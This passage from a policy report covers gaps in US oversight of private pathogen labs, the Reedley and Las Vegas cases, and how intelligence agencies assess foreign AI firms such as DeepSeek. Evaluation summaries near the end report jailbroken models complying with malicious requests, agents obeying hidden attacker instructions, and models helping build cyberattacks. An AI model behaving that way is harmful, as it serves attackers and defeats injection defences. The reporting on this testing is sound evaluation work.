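| Import permits | Bringing an infectious agent into the country | Yes |
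| Criminal ban on biological weapons | Having an organism with no peaceful justification | Yes, but investigators need a reason to look |
| 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research | Federal money for life-science research | No |
| NIH Guidelines on genetic engineering | NIH money for such work at the institution | No, though many companies follow them voluntarily |
| Federal biosafety manual | Nothing, because it is only advice | No |

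The strictest rules are the select-agent rules, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture enforce. A laboratory must register, its staff must pass an FBI background check, and inspectors visit. But the rules apply only to agents on a list with a few dozen entries. The list includes the original SARS virus and certain hybrids of it with the virus that causes COVID-19, but not the ordinary COVID-19 virus.

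If NIH, the medical research funder, pays for any genetic engineering at an institution such as a university, the NIH Guidelines cover all such work there, including projects that a company funds. A start-up without NIH funding does not have to follow the guidelines when it does the same experiment in its own building.

Suppose a company uses investors' money to make an unlisted respiratory virus spread more easily between animals, hoping to design a better vaccine. It buys the virus from an American supplier, so it needs no import permit. Its purpose is peaceful, and it has no product to submit for approval. The company may never have to tell a federal agency about the experiment. Howell (2026), in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, estimates that the private sector does roughly a quarter of American pathogen research, though most of that work is far less risky than this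 example.

### What the 2025 order asked for

President Trump acknowledged this gap in his executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order is mainly about "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. The work must also seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes, such as helping the agent resist treatment, changing which species it can infect, or recreating an extinct agent.

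Section 5 covers research without federal funding. It required the White House science office to develop and carry out a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" such work within 180 days, by 1 November 2025. If officials lacked the legal powers they needed, they had to send the President a proposal for new legislation by the same date.

More than a year after that date, there appears to be no public strategy or proposal. Officials may have sent the President one privately, since the order did not require publication. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the dispute over the new rules, says the government plans legislation on privately funded research. Congress would have to pass it.

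The government has issued a policy for research it pays for. The White House science office approved it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and it replaced the 2024 policy on dual-use research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) places the policy under section 4 of the order, which concerns federal oversight policy, not section 5.

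The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The law firm Butler Snow says it shifts oversight from a system based mainly on lists to one based on risk, and adds duties for institutions that receive federal life-science money. The government has therefore widened the range of organisms it oversees without extending the rules to companies that fund their own research. Its new policy on screening DNA orders has the same limit, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

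The penalties also depend on funding. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. This is a serious threat to a university, but matters little to a company that never planned to apply for grants. However, the order called for a reporting system that would cover privately funded work at institutions receiving federal money, as far as the law permits. That system could reveal some company-sponsored research at universities, but not research a company does on its own.

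### The warehouse in Reedley

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer named Jesalyn Harper noticed a green garden hose sticking out of a supposedly vacant warehouse in Reedley, a farming town of 26,000 people in California. Inside she found workers in lab coats, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. The operator was Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen wanted in Canada who was living under the name David He. His company, Universal Meditech, sold COVID-19 tests.

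A House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) investigated the following year. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, based partly on interviews with local officials, shows how little each agency knew:

- **The FBI** heard from Harper after her first visit. According to local officials, it told her about two months later that it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property.
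- **County and state health officials** inspected the warehouse in April and May 2023. The state had no record of it as a licensed laboratory or a producer of medical waste.
- **The CDC** refused to speak to local officials and sometimes hung up on them, they said, until their congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. CDC staff then visited for three days in May. They read the labels and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. They tested nothing, although many vials had coded labels or none, and local officials offered to pay.
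- **The Food and Drug Administration (FDA)** was interested in the company's test kits. Its agents arrested Zhu in October 2023 for selling misbranded devices and lying to them.

The CDC found no evidence of select agents, but it had looked only at labels. While destroying the samples in July, local officials reported finding a freezer marked "Ebola", which is a select agent. They had no photograph of it, and the bags inside were not marked "Ebola". The officials had destroyed the contents by the time the CDC replied the next morning, so nobody can now establish what the freezer held.

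A CDC official later told the city that the agency could not legally test samples that were not labelled as select agents. The committee disagreed, noting that the CDC had tested unlabelled powder during the 2001 anthrax attacks. Newsweek reported that the CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism. Either the law had a large gap or the CDC misunderstood its own powers.

Zhu's company had bought some of its pathogens from respected American laboratories. The committee noted that Americans must show photo ID to buy cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, which can be used to make methamphetamine, but no similar rule covers most pathogens. It concluded that nobody knows how many other hidden laboratories exist, because no system monitors them.

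The criminal case has since produced a less alarming explanation. In May 2026 a jury found Zhu guilty on all 12 counts. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* says that the FDA, CDC and FBI had concluded that the animals and pathogens were left over from a failed attempt to make COVID-19 tests in nearby Fresno and posed no risk to humans. The House committee had found no evidence that the company was making tests at Reedley, and it doubted that anyone would buy tests for most of the diseases named on the vials.

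The prosecutors' explanation is more plausible because they had three more years of investigation and testimony from employees. Their assurance about safety is harder to accept in full because the CDC declined to test the vials before the city destroyed them.

The prosecutors also revealed that other people had seen the pathogens before Harper did. In mid-2022, a customer who was suing the company won a court order to inspect its Fresno site. The inspection turned up animals in an unsealed area and refrigerators holding pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. Zhu tried to escape the lawsuit by moving the business to Reedley and changing its name.

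None of Zhu's convictions concerned the biological material, as Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, pointed out in ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). State workers returned on 9 November 2026 to remove what was left in the building, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026). Zhu has asked for a new trial, and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) gives 14 December as the latest sentencing date.

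### The house in Las Vegas

A linked case came to light three years after the first. On 31 January 2026, police and federal agents began searching two Las Vegas homes that were connected to people in the Reedley case and used as short-term rentals. *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a presentation by southern Nevada's counter-terrorism centre (SNCTC), says that someone had moved items from California to a home and an unlicensed laboratory site in the city. More items went from one Las Vegas address to another in late 2023, around the time that federal agents arrested Zhu and the House committee was investigating him.

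The case again seems to have started with ordinary people and local officials. Howell reports that several visitors to the house had become "deathly ill". ABC News' *1,000 samples sent for testing after possible biological lab found* (2026) cites sources who said the case began with a call about a code violation.

The FBI recovered 1,266 samples. Scientists tested the first 15 and found influenza A and B, and the county's police planned to have more tested. In March the FBI said that poor storage had badly degraded many of the materials, which limited what could be learned from them. Howell writes that Zhu apparently kept the laboratory running from custody, but the degraded samples and the Nevada centre's description of an "attempt to open" a laboratory are more consistent with neglected storage than a working laboratory. Zhu's lawyer told Newsday that Zhu was not involved in any laboratory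 at the house. Federal prosecutors later dropped a firearm charge against a man arrested in the investigation, according to *Feds drop case against man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation* (2026).

Reedley officials were not surprised. The Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026) reported Zieba as saying that anyone could have made the connection with a Google records search. Following up required an agency with that job, but no secret source. The Nevada centre listed the lack of clear authority to regulate or investigate such places among its main lessons.

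### Why biology leaves so few signatures

Officials walked through the Reedley warehouse, opened its freezers and questioned its workers, but still could not agree on what it was for. An intelligence analyst could not have told from a satellite image that the building held a laboratory.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because bomb material is scarce and hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as enough that it can no longer rule out a bomb. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, so a country would have to process about 3.5 tonnes of it even if it wasted nothing. Enriching that much takes many specialised machines. Inspectors can weigh what enters and leaves a plant, and particles wiped from its walls can reveal how far it has enriched uranium.

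An inspector who counts vials learns little about how much a laboratory could produce next week, because living organisms multiply. A harmless gut bacterium that divides every half hour divides 48 times in a day, so with unlimited food one cell would become 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. The owner can also destroy a culture before a visit and regrow it from a single frozen sample.

Equipment reveals little about a laboratory's purpose. Officials at Reedley found a biological safety cabinet, centrifuges, incubators and very cold freezers, all of which a hospital laboratory might have. A vaccine company also has good reasons to grow a pathogen and infect animals with it. Its work differs from a weapons project mainly in what the staff intend to do with the results.

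Purchases sometimes reveal a secret weapons programme. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq became suspicious partly because the country had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. But the inspectors had exceptional powers to demand records and visit sites, which Iraq had accepted after losing the 1991 Gulf War. No one has comparable powers over private laboratories in the United States.

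### How the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat

The largest known biological weapons programme used civilian biotechnology as its cover. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines but also employed thousands of scientists and technicians to develop weapons for the military.

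In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions, but outsiders could not prove the leak at the time or tell from a distance which of the country's many biological institutes were making weapons.

The breakthrough came from insiders, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991 and saw equipment that seemed far too large for its stated purposes, but their hosts denied any wrongdoing. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Later that year Biopreparat's former deputy head, now known as Ken Alibek, moved to the United States and supplied much more detail.

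Biopreparat had operated for about fifteen years before Pasechnik defected, despite its size and the attention that Western intelligence agencies paid to the Soviet Union. A small private laboratory would be even harder to find from outside and would have fewer employees who might talk. The law restricts intelligence agencies from placing secret sources inside American companies, so the equivalent of a defector there is a whistleblower. Howell recommends stronger protection for people who report unsafe or suspicious research.

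A whistleblower has to recognise that something is wrong and be willing to say so. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Zhu hired mobile phone salespeople, supermarket workers and stay-at-home parents. They were unlikely to know which vials would worry a biologist. Several testified that they knew they were deceiving customers but feared losing their jobs or being hurt by Zhu.

### Why the United States rejected inspections in 2001

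The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Member states spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added some. Under the 2001 draft, countries would declare certain sites every year, including biodefence laboratories and many vaccine plants. Officials from a new international body would visit some of these sites at random. A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an investigation.

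In July 2001 the United States announced that it could not support the draft protocol. The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put secret biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. The decision ended the negotiations and frustrated European allies that supported the text.

American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits for years. In biotechnology, the trade secret can be the organism itself. A company might spend a decade developing a strain of bacteria that makes a drug efficiently, and a visitor could carry off a few cells on a swab. Biotechnology companies therefore have good reason to ban swabs, which nuclear inspectors depend on. Companies also feared that a visit would start rumours that they were making weapons.

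The administration seemed to be saying that the visits would be both too weak and too intrusive, which is possible. The draft let the host limit what inspectors saw, so a careful cheat could hide the evidence, but an honest company could still expose something valuable. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder. Biopreparat, for example, would have had to declare many of its sites and defend its cover story to experts year after year, and somebody might have made a mistake.

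The government could protect trade secrets better in a domestic system, because the inspectors would be its own employees, who could go to prison for leaking what they saw. It would still have trouble distinguishing a dangerous laboratory from a harmless one.

### How false alarms swamp a good test

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is very rare. The figures in the following example are invented.

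Suppose a country has 10,000 biology laboratories, and people are misusing 5 of them. Officials develop a check based on purchases, staffing and waste. It catches 90 percent of the misused laboratories and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others.

- Misused laboratories flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- Harmless laboratories flagged: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Share of flags that are correct: 4.5 ÷ 104.5 ≈ 4 percent

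Officials would have about 104 laboratories to investigate, and only 4 or 5 of them would be doing anything wrong. A second check on those 104 could help a great deal. The next table assumes that the second check is as accurate as the first. In the last row, however, the two checks overlap, so a harmless laboratory that fails the first has a 50 percent chance of failing the second.

| Method | Misused laboratories flagged | Harmless laboratories flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
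|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Two independent checks | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Two overlapping checks | 4 | 50 | 7% |

The second check only works this well if it draws on different evidence. If the first check flags a laboratory for having many freezers and infected animals, sending an inspector to confirm this adds almost nothing. Comparing the laboratory's purchases with its scientific plans, or interviewing its staff, would add more. Two checks together also miss more misuse, about 1 of the 5 misused laboratories, compared with 1 in 10 for a single check.

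The result also depends on how common misuse is. With 50 misused laboratories instead of 5, the single check would be right about 31 percent of the time. No one knows how many private laboratories exist or how many are misused, so no one can say how well an actual check would perform. A register of laboratories would at least show how many exist.

If the next step after an alarm is a phone call or a request for records, a hundred false alarms may be worth it to find four dangerous laboratories. The same success rate would be hard to defend if each alarm led to a raid. In July 2026, the FBI and hazardous materials crews searched a home used by an 18-year-old graduate doing independent cancer research in Irvine, California, the second such response that year. The family's lawyer called it a misunderstanding over legal chemicals (Silva, 2026, *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after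 rental house raid*).

### How far new duties should go

Companies can use the same arithmetic to argue against broad monitoring, because nearly all the laboratories that would have to answer questions, keep extra records or wait for permission are harmless. A large drug company can hire staff to handle this, but a start-up with six scientists may lose weeks of work. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) notes that the commission (NSCEB) recommended simplifying regulation. Advarra's *The Executive Order that Brings Private Bioresearch Under Federal Oversight* (2025) predicted that section 5 of the order might require committee review for any private work that involves genetically engineering pathogens, though Advarra has a commercial interest in such reviews.

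The rules for federally funded research suggest what burden companies could face. According to Huxiu, 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 will stay suspended under the new policy, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Huxiu that the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all research related to infectious disease. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, warned that officials could apply the vague wording too loosely or too strictly. These critics are academics, but companies would face the same uncertainty if Congress extended the wording to them.

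Supporters of regulation reply that Congress can limit the duties to the riskiest experiments. It could require any laboratory, whoever funds it, to report work that is likely to produce one of the seven outcomes in the 2025 order. A company that engineers yeast or tests cancer drugs would usually have nothing to report. The vaccine company in the earlier example would have to report its work, because it wants to make a virus spread more easily.

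This is a good answer to the complaint about burden, but Congress would have to choose between a list of organisms and a rule based on risk. With a list, a company knows whether the rule applies to its work, but new or modified organisms can fall outside it. A rule based on risk can cover them, but the company has to predict the result of an experiment it has not yet done. Congress could combine the two by keeping the list and letting companies with doubtful cases ask a regulator for a quick answer before they start.

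A reporting duty would also do little about someone like Zhu, who lied to the FDA about his own name. Checks on buyers would work better against such people because they do not depend on the laboratory's honesty, and suppliers' records would give officials independent evidence. The House committee and Howell both favour identification rules for buying dangerous pathogens beyond the select agents.

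Howell urged Congress to pass two bills written in response to Reedley. The Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act would require regular evaluations of high-containment laboratories, which have special safeguards for dangerous organisms, and create a federal team to respond to suspicious ones. The Reedley warehouse had few safeguards, so these evaluations might well have missed it. The STOP Health Threats Act would give local law enforcement training and tools to recognise unsafe laboratories. It may be the more useful bill, since a local official found the Reedley warehouse.

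## Tracking foreign companies

Matheny wanted US intelligence agencies, which have more freedom abroad than at home, to study AI and synthetic biology companies in authoritarian states. The best-known test of how well they were already doing this is the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which had published most of its methods before investors noticed and panicked.

### DeepSeek's two releases

The hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason through problems step by step. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them.

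| | V3 | R1 (further training only) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | 512 Nvidia H800s |
| Chip-hours | 2.79 million | 147,000 |
| Stated cost | $5.6 million | $294,000 |
| When DeepSeek published the cost | December 2024 | September 2025 |

DeepSeek calculated both costs by assuming that an H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, rents for $2 an hour.

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell nearly 17 percent as investors wondered whether AI developers would need far fewer chips than expected. The company lost $589 billion in market value (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*), which Nusca (2025) called the largest one-day loss for any company in US history.

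Investors were reacting to the V3 figure, because DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until eight months later, as CTV News reported. The V3 figure had been public for a month and covered less than many people thought. Interconnects warned in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that it counted only the last training run and left out earlier research and experiments, among other costs. Estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

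V3 was still unusually efficient. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta had used 11 times as many chip-hours to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. An outsider could also check whether DeepSeek's figure was plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

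6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Over 2.79 million chip-hours, that comes to about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. This is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed in a standard number format, which is realistic. The calculation supports the stated hours but cannot reveal failed runs or other chips DeepSeek owned.

DeepSeek had published much of its method earlier. In May 2024, its paper on the V2 model described the two main ways the model saved computing power, which were to send each token through only a few specialised parts of the model and to store a compressed record of the text so far. A February 2024 paper on mathematics introduced the training technique that DeepSeek later used for R1. The company also put a preview of R1 online in November 2024.

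### What kind of surprise it was

US intelligence agencies have not made public what they knew about DeepSeek before January 2025. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, notes reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot in autumn 2024. But senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, so the piece infers that the agencies had not warned them properly. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because the agencies may have written a good warning that senior officials did not read.

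On the public evidence, the main failure was that people paid too little attention to the V2 and V3 papers, which were publicly available. Some also misread the information, at least among investors, where many treated the cost of one training run as the cost of building a frontier AI company. These mistakes were not confined to government, as many leading AI developers said they were surprised too.

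Other questions did require intelligence collection, because DeepSeek's papers do not reveal how many chips it had in total or how far it relied on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The House Select Committee on the CCP claimed in 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably distilled leading US models unlawfully. According to HSToday, the committee also claimed that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that the United States now bars from export to China. Nvidia said it had delivered the 512 H800s used for R1 before the restrictions took effect. Nvidia's statement and the committee's claim about chips could both be true, because they may concern different chips.

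The Cipher Brief argues that people who knew where to look could have seen signs of DeepSeek's abilities. It cites admiring profiles in the Chinese press from 2023, a large new office, and a Hangzhou programme that reimburses AI developers for up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) of computing a year. These would have been poor warnings by themselves, since many start-ups have good press, large offices and subsidies. An analyst who followed all such start-ups would have had the same trouble with false alarms as an inspector of biology laboratories. The technical papers were a better guide, and private analysts at SemiAnalysis had already written about DeepSeek's abilities.

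### Ways to study a foreign company

Analysts can combine at least eight kinds of evidence.

| Source | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | Methods, model size, chips used and who works together | The company leaves out failures and may hold back its best work |
| Patents | Inventors, partners and long-term plans, especially in biotechnology | Applications appear late, and many describe things nobody will build |
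| Hiring | New sites, missing skills and planned projects | Companies advertise jobs they never fill |
| Procurement records | Sales to the army or police, and large equipment purchases | Ordinary office software can look like a military project, and secret contracts do not appear |
| Corporate records | Owners, investors, subsidiaries and sometimes revenue | Owners can hide behind shell companies |
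| Chip supply | Roughly how much computing power the company has | Official figures miss smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres |
| Tests of released models | What a model can do and how easily someone could misuse it | The company may have a stronger model it has not released |
| Secret sources | Unreleased work, intentions and private dealings with officials | An informant may lie, or may know only one team's work |

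How much the records contain depends partly on how a company raises money. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, the first major Chinese AI developer to do so. Analysts can now see that its revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022, but they have no comparable accounts for DeepSeek.

Finding records is often easier than deciding which ones matter. The Washington Times (2024) described Datenna, a company whose software tracks 500,000 Chinese organisations with some link to military buyers or defence research. About 800 Chinese organisations were on US blacklists at the time. Datenna's managing director, the former CIA officer Martijn Rasser, thought the government could make a security case for restricting most of the 500,000, but advised it to concentrate on about 2,000. Rasser was promoting a product, but with so many organisations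 to sort through, more data would not have been enough to pick out DeepSeek.

Sources that seem to agree may share an origin. A news story, a database entry and an intelligence report can all rest on one company press release. Testing a model is valuable partly because the results do not depend on the company's own claims.

### What CAISI's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department office, tests frontier models, including Chinese ones. It has published results for these models, most recently with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

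| Model | Developer | Published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.1 | DeepSeek | September 2025 | The best US model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | The strongest Chinese model so far, but behind the leading US models |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | May 2026 | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | July 2026 | About six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking |
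| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, but well behind the best US models |

CAISI combines tests of different difficulty with a method from school examinations. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the pattern of successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty matches its ability, and every additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

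DeepSeek's own results made V4 look as good as US models released two months earlier. They differed from CAISI's results largely because of the choice of tests. On a public mathematics test, V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On a private CAISI test that involved rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A developer cannot train its model on questions it has never seen. CAISI also chose its tests before it knew the results.

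Independent testing also suggested that GLM-5.2 was less capable than early comparisons had implied. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that people compared the model with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 when Z.ai released it in June 2026. A month later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was as capable overall as a US model from December 2025. The assessment also found that, in a set of ten tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop working cyberattacks.

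A foreign model's safeguards matter as much as its ability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for US models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on US models to obey hidden instructions from an attacker.

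CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, and the Commerce Secretary used these 2025 results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese companies. In 2025 it found that a comparable US model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best, but seven months later it found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its closest US competitor on five of seven tests. Officials who relied on the first price comparison for a year would have been wrong for much of that time.

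A model's average score can understate the danger it poses. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, although the simulation had no human defenders.

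Researchers disagree about how far behind China is partly because they measure different things. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that the gap between Chinese and competing models could widen to as much as nine months. Chinese companies could fall further behind overall and still catch up in hacking, which worries governments most.

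In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This gave defenders a short warning, but the delay was voluntary. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it and running it on its own servers, which it cannot do with a model whose parameters the company has not released. By the time CAISI can test an open-weight model this way, attackers can download it too.

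### Private companies and the Chinese state

A private Chinese company can have the state as an investor, customer, landlord and source of subsidies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House Select Committee on the CCP, reported that leading developers were withstanding heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Its report includes an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force, and some of the evidence is classified.

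China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation to support the state's intelligence work. Officials could use it to demand help from DeepSeek, but the law is not evidence that they have done so. Because it applies to every organisation, it does not help an analyst decide which companies to track.

The blurred line between companies and the state makes it hard to rank intelligence priorities by country and threat. If analysts treat every Chinese company as part of the state, thousands become top priorities at once. If they wait for proof of military or government control, they can leave a hedge fund's AI project near the bottom of the list until it releases a world-class model. Analysts would do better to rank companies first by what they can build, then use their links to the state to judge who might benefit from it.

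The number of companies in the field is also growing. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three US frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. The US government therefore needs a way to notice new companies as well as good files on those it already knows.

The U.S. Congress addressed part of this problem in the 2026 intelligence act. Section 6706 requires the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress a list of Chinese businesses and institutions that support the military, and to update it for two years. Section 6707 creates a single manager for all intelligence collection on China. The list should help with companies that already have military ties, but it may help less with companies like DeepSeek, which surprised people mainly because of its engineering.

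### Chinese money in American biotechnology

CAISI can download some foreign AI models and test them, but analysts of biotechnology depend more on information about investments, licences and people. Section 6616 of the act ordered the Director to write a strategy for learning more about Chinese investment in US biotechnology, and about how Chinese organisations acquire intellectual property that originated in that sector. The strategy also had to state what extra money or legal powers the agencies needed.

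Suppose a Chinese company puts money into an American venture fund, which then buys 8 percent of a start-up in Boston. The start-up's records may name only the fund. If the investor is passive and gets no access to technical information, the deal may not need a government security review. An analyst would have to match the fund's investors to Chinese corporate records, then find out whether the start-up later licensed a discovery to a related company. The start-up is a US person, so intelligence agencies have to focus on the foreign investor.

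Congress named the CIA and the intelligence offices of the Treasury, Defense, Energy and State Departments as partners in the strategy. It did not name the FBI, which has the strongest powers to investigate inside the country, though the Director can add it.

The strategy also covers only American discoveries that go to China, not discoveries made there. The Cipher Brief observes that American companies increasingly license new drugs from Chinese firms, which can often develop them faster and more cheaply. The separate National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese biotechnology is supposed to help the government understand Chinese discoveries.

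### Proposals for better intelligence

DeepSeek's published papers support the case for stronger open-source intelligence. Usher, Kurata and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Innovation*, proposed a partnership between the agencies and private companies that already gather public data, followed by a dedicated open-source organisation. Its staff could do much of their work without secret material, so it could hire specialists sooner and share reports more widely. Limited access to Chinese sources weakens the proposal. China restricts what foreigners can reach online, and some Chinese data providers have cut off overseas users since 2023. People outside the new organisation might also not read its reports, even if they are excellent.

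A regular net assessment would make someone responsible for comparing American and foreign technology. The Cipher Brief recommends that the National Intelligence Council produce one every year and brief the public on it. But intelligence agencies know little about unreleased American models, so they could assess only the foreign side unless US companies cooperated. They would also need to update the assessment more than once a year, because CAISI's findings on cost changed so quickly.

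Agencies also need people who understand business. Casey Blackburn, who led the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's unit for economic security and emerging technology, told a 2024 conference that agencies were "very short" of business knowledge. The former CIA analyst Beth Sanner said they lacked people who understood mergers and acquisitions. She had once refused an employee's request to take a business degree, and expected to lose that person to a private company anyway. An accountant, for example, would have asked at once what DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out.

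More than two years later, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the agencies had still not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The Cipher Brief attributes some of the difficulty to the agencies' own rules, under which a conversation with an American company can count as foreign intelligence collection and require a lengthy review. Relaxing those rules would be cheaper than creating an agency, but someone would still have to protect the companies' secrets.

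Allies offer specialists and a different perspective. Usher and colleagues want allies to share directly with one another instead of passing most material through Washington. The two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 is a small example, with results published a week after the model's release. Allies may also see misuse first. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that a hacker used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026. Sharing is harder when the company is based in an allied country, because that ally may want to protect it.

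### The charge of economic espionage

When a government spies on foreign companies, people may suspect that it does so for economic gain. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the National Security Agency had targeted Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, said that if this was true, the motive was economic.

US policy addresses this charge by limiting the purposes for which agencies may collect such information. President Obama's 2014 directive on intercepted communications allowed agencies to collect foreign companies' commercial information and trade secrets only to protect the security of the United States or its partners and allies, not to give American companies a competitive advantage. President Biden repeated the rule in a 2022 order. The Obama directive also made clear that agencies could look for trade or sanctions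 violations and for foreign governments' influence over companies, which covers many of the questions about Chinese developers.

Under this policy, an agency could tell the President how many chips DeepSeek has or whether the Chinese military uses its models. It could not steal an unpublished training method and give it to OpenAI. The distinction is clear in these cases, but President Trump's 2026 order also calls for intelligence on foreign AI that threatens American competitiveness. Officials might use a secret report on DeepSeek to set export controls or subsidies that help American companies as a group, and Chinese officials are unlikely to see much difference between that and stealing secrets for a single company.

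Matheny's plan to give outside scientists security clearances adds another difficulty, because an engineer who studies DeepSeek's secret work for the government cannot forget it when designing an American model. Agencies could limit such experts to questions that do not require trade secrets and record what each one sees. They could also start with published papers and tests of released models, which nobody can fairly call theft, and use secret collection only for what a company has built but not released.

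## Requiring companies to report

The simplest way for a government to learn about a company within its borders is to require it by law to report. California and the EU already have such laws for AI, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. But the two state laws define reportable incidents so narrowly that the best-known AI incident of 2026 did not qualify in California.

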